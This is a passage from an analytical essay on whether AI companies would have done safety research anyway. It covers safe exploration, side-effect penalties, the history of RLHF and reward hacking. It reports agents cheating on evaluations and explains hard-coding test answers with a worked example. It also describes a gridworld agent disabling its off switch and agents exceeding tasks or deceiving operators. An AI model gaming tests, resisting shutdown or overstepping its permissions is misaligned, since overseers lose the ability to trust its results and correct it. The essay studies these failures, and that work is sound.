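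For language-model agents, which act through software tools, the main approach has instead been training on preferences. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a primary method for making language models both safe and helpful. Its experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark in which one language model simulates the results of an agent's actions and another scores the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. The separate scores resemble Safety Gym's split between cost and reward. An agent in ToolEmu can delete a simulated file without harming anyone, so simulation has again removed much of the need for safe exploration.

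### Exploring to gain skill or to correct a goal

Another criticism of constrained reinforcement learning is that it merely moves the alignment problem to the cost function, which someone still has to write and which may leave out something important. Ray and colleagues replied that an agent could learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjectured that costs would transfer between tasks better than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

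The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised a related question in *Exploring safe exploration*, the post on which Aray was commenting. Researchers often describe safe exploration as avoiding accidental mistakes, and Hubinger asked whose mistakes these are. For an engineer, an accident is any failure that nobody intended, which covers most of AI safety. From the model's perspective, it is a failure to achieve what the model was trying to do. Hubinger called avoiding this second kind of failure "just a capabilities problem", because a model that avoids it is more competent.

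He also distinguished capability exploration, which helps a system pursue the goal it already has, from objective exploration, which gathers information that would help people correct that goal. For example, the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Capability exploration might teach it a faster way over the obstacles, making it better only at pursuing the wrong goal. Objective exploration might lead it to try both the coin and the far wall, so that the rewards would show which one its designers wanted.

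An agent that already has a goal will, by default, explore only in ways that serve that goal, so Hubinger thought objective exploration would need separate work. He did not dismiss Safety Gym, but described its purpose as reducing how much exploration during training hurts the agent's performance on its assigned task. Safety Gym's designers specify what counts as unsafe, so an agent can learn to avoid known hazards without producing new information about whether its goal is right.

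Rohin Shah, who had also disputed Critch's low scores, objected that Hubinger had confused two kinds of exploration. Exploration within an episode is part of the learned policy. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 would check how much health a monster had in the current match. Exploration across episodes comes from the training algorithm, which makes the agent try different actions in different runs to learn what earns reward. People design that algorithm, and in ordinary episodic training a model cannot steer it towards its own goals. Hubinger accepted the distinction and used it in his later account, but noted that it blurs when a system keeps learning during use. Aray expected episode boundaries to disappear eventually.

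Shah also defended the engineer's definition of a mistake. He thought it made sense for existing systems, such as a self-driving car that developers want to train without a single collision, because engineers know what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide training. He agreed that the definition would not suit very powerful systems. But he thought none of the algorithms in Safety Gym improved exploration from the agent's own perspective, so it was misleading to treat them as helping a model pursue its private goals.

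Shah also did not think objective exploration needed an entirely new theory, because an agent that is uncertain about what people want will look for information about their wishes as it would for anything else useful. Hubinger replied that it was far from clear how to produce such an agent, how to verify that one had succeeded, or which possible goals the agent should consider.

This debate suggests that industry would have been more likely to do some parts of this work than others. A company that trains machines in the real world has good reason to prevent costly mistakes during training, and it wants agents that explore efficiently. It has less reason to pay for exploration that tests whether a goal is right when the product already seems to work. Even if the company uses constraints, they may not cover what Critch called externalities, such as noise that disturbs the neighbours.

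ReQueST, a method from the industrial laboratory DeepMind, served both purposes. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes how it trains a model of what people want before the agent acts in the real environment. The system generates imaginary sequences of actions for a person to score. Some look highly rewarding and may reveal loopholes, some look very bad, and others are novel or are cases where the system's prediction of the person's answer is especially uncertain. A commenter in the discussion with Hubinger linked the uncertain cases to objective exploration, because a person's answers to them can correct the system's model of the goal.

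ReQueST is a method for training an agent to recognize dangerous states without visiting them. In a simple navigation task, an agent trained this way never entered a trap that lay outside the area where earlier methods had collected data. However, DeepMind used simulated people, and the method needs a good model of how the environment responds to actions, which is hard to get in complicated settings. The work shows that a company's researchers studied the problem, but not that a product team would have done so for commercial reasons.

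*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to more recent training. It separates what a model does while it explores from why it does it and how it perceives itself. For example, a model might fix a piece of software to help the user or merely to pass a test. If the result is the same, both motives earn the same reward. Developers have strong reasons to shape which actions a model tries, because better exploration leads to higher rewards. Riché and colleagues think developers probably have weaker reasons to shape its motives.

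They also suggest that, because reward does not determine a model's motives, developers might be able to influence those motives without preventing the model from finding high-scoring behaviour. The claim about incentives rests on argument rather than measurement, and companies may come to care about motives if bad ones later cause visible failures. Researchers have also begun to ask whether a model could influence its own training by choosing what to explore.

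### Relative reachability

Constraints work best when designers can list what an agent must avoid, which is rarely possible for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked out the kind of general penalty that Amodei and colleagues had looked for. At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is a baseline state used for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a complete ban on irreversible changes, this lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is high enough, while giving it a reason to walk around a vase.

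Krakovna and colleagues based their measure on which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. R is close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all. Relative reachability then averages the losses over every state s in the set S of possible states:

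d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

In the box grid from the DeepMind suite, the short route pushes a box into a corner and a longer one pushes it aside. Suppose the grid has 100 states and the penalty is the fraction of them that the agent can no longer reach. If the corner push puts 40 states out of reach and the other push puts 5 out of reach, the penalties are 0.40 and 0.05. If the longer route scores two points less before penalties, the agent will choose it once the penalty weight β exceeds 2/0.35, or about 5.7.

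In the experiment, an agent with no penalty pushed the box into the corner, as did an agent with a simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable. The simpler penalty was the same for the push into the corner and the push on the safe route, because both left the agent on the other side of the box and were therefore strictly irreversible. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the safe route and performed almost perfectly.

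Krakovna and colleagues also tested the two baselines that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had discussed. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When the baseline was what would have happened had the agent never acted, it rescued a vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at just that step avoided both problems. But for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and spilling coffee in the car would not count as a side effect when compared with a crash.

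### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They gave it a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its main reward R. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could get by taking action a in state s and then pursuing i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the adjusted reward are

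Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble what people want. Breaking a factory machine makes it harder to produce many different things, so avoiding changes that affect many goals should also protect a goal the designers forgot. Turner and colleagues used randomly generated goals, and as few as five were enough.

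Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for gains in ability as well as losses. This matters in a grid where the agent shuts down before reaching its goal unless it disables an off switch within two steps. Suppose the agent expects 2 points on some auxiliary goal if it lets the shutdown happen and 20 if it disables the switch. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this change, but attainable utility preservation penalizes the 18-point gain.

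In the experiment, the agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, while agents with relative reachability or a penalty only on losses disabled it. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass if it used the same design choices. Their successful agent planned with a perfect model of the grid. A version without such a model failed unless the penalty was so large that it also kept the agent from completing ordinary tasks.

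This result is relevant to the claim that accident research does little about catastrophic risk. If an agent accepts shutdown, people can correct a faulty goal before it does more damage. Turner later included this work in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Still, an agent leaving a switch alone in a tiny grid is very weak evidence of how a capable system would behave when it can foresee many ways to avoid correction.

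### Why companies did not adopt the penalties

Krakovna and colleagues said that the exact form of relative reachability was impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares all pairs of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced larger test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. It concluded that both penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli made some progress in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks and found that preserving the ability to pursue a single random goal prevented many side effects and only modestly reduced performance on the main task.

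No company appears to have reported using either penalty in a product, although DeepMind funded the work on relative reachability. The 2019 study of attainable utility preservation came from two universities, with support from the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit. Both penalties therefore came more from an interest in safety than from demand for a product.

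One explanation is that the work was valuable and industry neglected it. The underlying problem has since appeared in commercial models. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine while working in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and could not undo the deletion. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. Developers can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but not an email that an agent has already sent, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out. That review found only two benchmarks for the safe behaviour of agents in 2023 and a large, fragmented collection by early 2026. Interest grew once companies began deploying agents, several years after the work on penalties.

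Companies may instead have ignored the penalties because they were not useful. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation for language-model agents. They noted that the original version required optimal values for every auxiliary goal, offered no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and gave no guarantee about how often violations would occur. Penalizing every change in ability can also stop an agent from making improvements that people want. And a penalty does little good if the agent misjudges what an action will do, as may have happened with the deleted machine.

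Language models also weaken one of the original reasons for a general penalty. The gridworld agents had no information about vases or off switches beyond their reward and penalty. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and developers can tell it to ask before deleting anything. *TheMCPCompany* suggests involving a person as one possible remedy. Krakovna and colleagues had doubted that human oversight would teach agents a general habit of avoiding side effects, and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. Their concern still has some force, because a small number of adversarial training examples can undo a language model's safety training.

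The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations. Companies did not solve side effects in advance, which supports Critch's expectation that the area would stay fairly neglected. But the failures of commercial agents show only that the problem matters, not that either penalty would have prevented them. Comparing an agent that has such a penalty with one that asks for permission, on the same tasks, would provide much better evidence. If the penalty prevented harm that permission requests missed, there would be a strong case that the research was both neglected and valuable. If it prevented nothing extra, the early work would have been hard to replace but of little practical use, except for what researchers learned about baselines and shutdown.

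## Reward learning and the dispute over RLHF

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of reward learning in 2017, and OpenAI used it in 2022 to train ChatGPT, one of the most successful software products in history. The side-effect penalties led to no comparable product, so the charge that safety research advanced capabilities is most serious for reward learning. Researchers who agree on this history still disagree about whether the work brought dangerous AI closer by days or by months.

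### Fitting a reward to human comparisons

Many tasks are easy to judge but hard to specify. Anyone can tell whether a robot has scrambled an egg, but nobody knows how to write a reward function that measures this from the robot's sensor data. In reward learning, people instead compare two attempts and choose the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices.

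If the reward model gives attempts A and B the rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose r_A is 2 and r_B is 1. The probability that the person chooses A is then 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, −log P, for the choices people made. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the model more.

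Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Statisticians have used this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, since 1952. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn high rewards from the reward model. People have to judge only a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, and the reward model scores the attempts that nobody has time to look at.

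### The 2017 experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested reward learning on simulated robots and Atari games. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", worked on it at OpenAI with researchers from DeepMind.

The agent never received the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called them equal or said they could not compare them. A comparison usually took three to five seconds. To allow for rater mistakes, the formula treated 10% of answers as random, which would lower the 73% in the example to 71%. The contractors kept answering while the agent learned, so the reward model was also trained on the agent's latest behaviour.

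On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, by giving 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. Each robotics result with human raters came from a single run, so the figures are rough.

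When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, some agents learned the wrong behavior. One learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

The main finding was that training an agent with human feedback could be inexpensive. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari experiment cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, some of it from 2011. Their contribution was to make the basic idea work with modern neural networks on much more complex tasks. Other researchers in that line could probably have taken the same step, but it is unclear when they would have done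 so.

### InstructGPT

Christiano had wanted to apply the method to language models from the start, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then built a larger team, which finished its first language model project in 2019. After another project on summarizing text, part of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's commercial models.

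Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the result, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. Such a model might respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This kind of imitation is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these with the formula above. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to improve the imitation model's score, which for an answer y to a prompt x was

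r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's output, π is the probability that the new model gives this answer, and π_SFT is the probability that the imitation model gives it. The number β sets how heavily the score penalizes departures from the imitation model.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2 points and another 3, but the new model has become 20 times as likely as the imitation model to give the 3-point answer. The penalty on that answer is β times the logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the answer's score falls to 2.7, still above the 2-point answer. If β is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the score falls to 1.5, below the 2-point answer.

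The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of a model that OpenAI trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

The table shows how often raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of other models that also had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

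| Compared with | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0, another such collection | 79% |

Raters even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. The final stage of training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, an argument that a company interested only in sales could also have used.

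As used in InstructGPT, RLHF mainly made the model more useful, and the safety results were weaker. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of bias, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the user asked for toxicity. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training, and in most cases the model did what users asked even if that could cause harm.

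### ChatGPT

John Schulman, another author of "Concrete Problems", led the creation of ChatGPT. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024, he said that it grew out of a project on answering questions by browsing the web. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, so the next version had to be conversational. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and let friends and family use it for some time before the public release that November.

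Schulman thought the conversational format had improved the training data, because contractors found it hard to judge whether a model had completed a text helpfully but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. He also found that fairly simple methods reduced false statements but did not eliminate them. Both improvements made the model safer to rely on and easier to sell.

### Christiano's defence

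In 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF as a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems, a description also quoted in *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. He recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He argued that a warning that RLHF will not fix some speculative problem persuades few people when nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem, and that a working system also lets researchers test their predictions about how it will fail.

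More ambitious proposals use the same components. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help a person evaluate the work of a more capable system. Both require a model to learn from a limited number of expensive judgements. A laboratory that can't train a model this way on simple comparisons has little chance of doing so on complicated ones.

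Christiano responded to the charge that RLHF hastened AI by saying it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, since imitation worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more important, but he also thought it would become increasingly certain that someone would have developed it anyway. He thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to blocking improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and voters would resist new ones. He also expected such a delay to be followed by faster and more abrupt progress once people noticed what models could already do.

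Critics had also argued that RLHF hides problems by training models not to look bad. Christiano replied that developers can still train models without RLHF, and that they would otherwise have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes. He accepted that most of the benefits he claimed would not be real if training on human evaluations could never work for powerful AI, but he did not think anyone had shown that it could never work.

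He found the argument about timing the most convincing one against the work. He had expected debate, and methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to give interesting results with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about 100. Most of the planned follow-up work had to wait for much larger models. By then, others might have developed RLHF anyway, and safety researchers could have spent the intervening time on methods that suited smaller models. This admission weakens his case considerably, because people gained less from the head start.

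### Habryka's criticism

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in reply that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that companies could not stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers finer control than imitation did. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

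Habryka also said that, in earlier arguments, people who worked on RLHF had told him their work would probably not happen without them. They had also said it could not be very valuable commercially, because if it were, capabilities researchers would already be doing it. Christiano said he had always expected someone to develop RLHF sooner or later, and that the benefit was having it early enough to start on the next problem.

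The dispute over RLHF depends on three factual questions: whether another company would soon have used RLHF, whether imitation would have worked as well, and how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI development.

### Whether another company would have used RLHF

Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind did describe a chatbot trained with RLHF, called Sparrow, in September 2022, but Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and co-wrote the paper.

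Christiano answered that Schulman's team would have built something equally good without the earlier safety research, since Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka did not accept this as evidence about industry, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety.

Other researchers had been working on similar methods. Ouyang and colleagues list projects from 2016 to 2020 that used human feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation and story generation, and note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data for their own products. Some form of RLHF would therefore very likely have appeared anyway, but the slow response to GPT-3 suggests that it could have taken years rather than months.

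On this evidence, the views of two critics of safety research also conflict. In 2020, Critch gave preference learning a neglect score of only 1/10 because he expected companies to want it. If Habryka is right, companies were slow to take up its most valuable application. The more the research hastened ChatGPT, the further industry was from doing it anyway, and this trade-off underlies the neutral-or-harmful dilemma.

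TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a write-up of an interview Schulman gave after leaving OpenAI, quotes him as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, nobody built an enormously valuable product for several years after it became possible, which supports Habryka's view that much depends on who happens to try. It also suggests that the delay was not due to a lack of RLHF, since the 2017 paper was already public. But Schulman's claim is a guess, and people at the time did not know which approach would work.

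### Imitation as a substitute

If supervised fine-tuning would have produced an equally good ChatGPT, RLHF did little to speed up AI development or to make ChatGPT safer than it would otherwise have been.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) argued that an agent that imitates people cannot do much better than they do, whereas an agent with a learned reward can keep improving. In the InstructGPT study, raters preferred the RLHF model to the imitation model 73% of the time, but the imitation model had learned from a single set of human-written answers, and supervised methods can do better than that.

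Christiano relied on a comparison between two of OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on model answers that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences. Other commenters warned that the two models might also differ in their training data. Both models also learned from human ratings, so the comparison is between two ways of using human judgement and cannot show how well a company would have done without it.

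Habryka thought that Sydney, Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, was better evidence. It became notorious in February 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the result was not commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those models had RLHF.

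The disagreement was partly about whether to measure average or worst-case performance. A company worried about its reputation cares a lot about failures that users provoke, so two models with modestly different average ratings could still differ greatly in commercial value. If RLHF helped most with these failures, it also made a real contribution to safety.

Schulman's account is the most informative because he knew how OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made it with the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold. Schulman said that one round of training on purely human-written answers would not have been enough. Outsiders could have got "pretty close", he said, if they had been able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and had done several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, but this would not have been easy. He also thought OpenAI's previous RLHF model would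 have been fairly close to ChatGPT with a chat interface.

His answer suggests that reinforcement learning was replaceable but that repeated human judgement of the model's own outputs was not. Later methods point the same way. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model, including direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the fact that the best possible model under InstructGPT's scoring rule satisfies

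r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for any two answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the preference formula subtracts one reward from the other. The language model's probabilities can therefore replace the reward. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A two-thirds of the time. DPO adjusts the language model directly until these predictions fit the choices people made.

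### Estimates of the acceleration

Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, but not in the top ten.

He first rejected Habryka's figure of $10 billion as unreasonable. GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and many other things had also affected investment, and he thought that if each had an effect of that size, the total would far exceed the actual variation. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed because the variances of independent effects add, rather than their standard deviations. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each contribute a standard deviation of $10 billion, since 100 ×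 10² = 100².

Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI, which he guessed was between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023. Christiano then found the $10 billion, an increase of 2–5%, plausible. He estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year.

| What would have been absent | Estimate by | Delay to advanced AI |
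|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work from 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure was higher partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI spending does, and to speed it up three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the labs that had been leading, and likely to make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

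These estimates are for different things. The release of ChatGPT also depended on GPT-3.5, the free website and the decision to publish. If RLHF accounted for half the effect, as Habryka claimed, its share of his range is four to eight weeks. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.005 percentage points of catastrophic risk per day, Christiano's few days would add about 0.02 points of risk and Habryka's four to eight weeks would add 0.14 to 0.28 points. The benefits of early RLHF could plausibly outweigh the smaller increase, but they would have to be substantial to outweigh the larger one.

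Later events have not settled the dispute. By one bank's estimate, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. Its success shows that the product was important, but not how much of its appeal came from RLHF. Christiano believed that people had badly underestimated language models and that GPT-4 would have corrected this within months. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. That supports Christiano's view that ChatGPT's release moved the public reaction forward by months rather than years, although OpenAI also relied on RLHF to make GPT-4 ready for users.

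### Leaving RLHF to product teams

Another criticism is about what safety researchers should do next, even if the early research was worthwhile. One forum commenter, who was unsure of the argument, suggested that AI companies will use human feedback by default because they want their products to behave well, and that people worry about AI risk because they think this will not be enough. The commenter concluded that safety researchers should let product teams develop RLHF and study the problems it fails to fix, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want.

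Another commenter broadly agreed but saw exceptions. They thought product teams would probably not try to push a reward model's error rate extremely low, as the AI safety organization Redwood Research had. The commenter also saw it as progress that anyone could take RLHF for granted, because ten years earlier people worried about AI had not known how a designer could write human values into a reward function.

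The argument that industry would have done the work anyway is much stronger for RLHF research done now than for the work of 2017. Few machine-learning researchers thought the method practical then, whereas companies now have a strong reason to pay for a better version. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, complained that discussions of RLHF tend to mix up separate questions, such as whether it is a promising alignment strategy and whether it is just capabilities research. Christiano himself said that improving RLHF does not automatically count as alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

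### Rewards without human judges

Post-training, the training that follows text prediction, became more important after ChatGPT. In 2024, Patel noted that the latest GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training. He listed better data, more data and more rounds of deploying models and collecting data among the causes, so RLHF alone does not explain the gain. He also expected companies to spend a larger share of their computing on post-training.

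Much of that spending has gone into rewards that do not come from people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a language model that compared answers against written principles. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems and for computer code that passed tests. These are called verifiable rewards because a program can check the answers. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program can check the answer.

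Preference training is therefore still used alongside the newer methods, including for the language-model agents discussed earlier. Companies seldom publish how they divide training between human, automated and verifiable rewards, so the balance in 2026 is uncertain.

Verifiable rewards weaken the claim that RLHF drives capabilities today, since a model can now learn mathematics and programming without anyone comparing its answers. They also fit the view that industry develops a training method quickly once it seems likely to improve products. But they work only where a correct answer can be checked, and Christiano and his colleagues started from tasks for which nobody could write such a check. Judging a long research report or a company's plan still takes a person, or a model trained to predict a person's judgment, and judging becomes harder as the work approaches the limit of what the person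 understands.

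## Reward hacking: did commercial pressure solve it?

Reward hacking is an old accident problem that has become newly important with the use of rewards that a program can check. The program tests only what its developers thought to check, so a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task. Few faults spoil a product more directly, because customers who pay for working software don't want software that merely passes its tests. Reward hacking is therefore a good test of the claim that industry would have solved accident problems anyway. If commercial pressure alone can solve such problems, we would expect it to have solved this one early.

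### How a model learns to satisfy the tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and it can read the tests, which check that the first prime is 2, the fifth is 11 and the tenth is 29. If it writes a program that calculates primes but makes a small counting error, the program fails. It could instead write three lines that return 2 for 1, 11 for 5 and 29 for 10. That program passes every test but can't find any other prime. Programmers call this hard-coding. It gets the same reward as a correct program, so training makes the model more likely to do it again.

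Hard-coding can spread quickly during training. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are hard-coded and always pass, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 5 hard-coded and 19 honest ones are rewarded, so 21% of the rewarded attempts are hard-coded. If the next attempts resemble the rewarded ones, that share rises to 57% after a second round and 87% after a third. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the share would be only about 7% after three rounds. Real training changes a model more gradually, but shortcuts still have the greatest advantage on tasks the model can rarely solve honestly.

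*Countdown-Code* (2026) observed such a change in a controlled setting where models could edit both their programs and the tests. Models capable of legitimate mathematical reasoning abandoned it for exploits that took less effort.

A company can block the prime-number trick by testing the model on inputs it has never seen, such as the hundredth prime. But an agent that can search files and run software may find the answers to those tests, so engineers have more to protect each time they give it a new tool.

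### A model whose ability METR could not measure

In June 2026, reward hacking kept METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, from reliably estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

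| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed the post before publication, though METR said it changed no conclusions as a result.

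GPT-5.6 Sol was not an isolated case. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks and documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators or both. METR drew these incidents from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests, so the count includes only those that people noticed and disclosed.

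### Rates across companies

Four other sets of tests allow comparisons between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) counted exploits by agents that could use software tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules of the exercise. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

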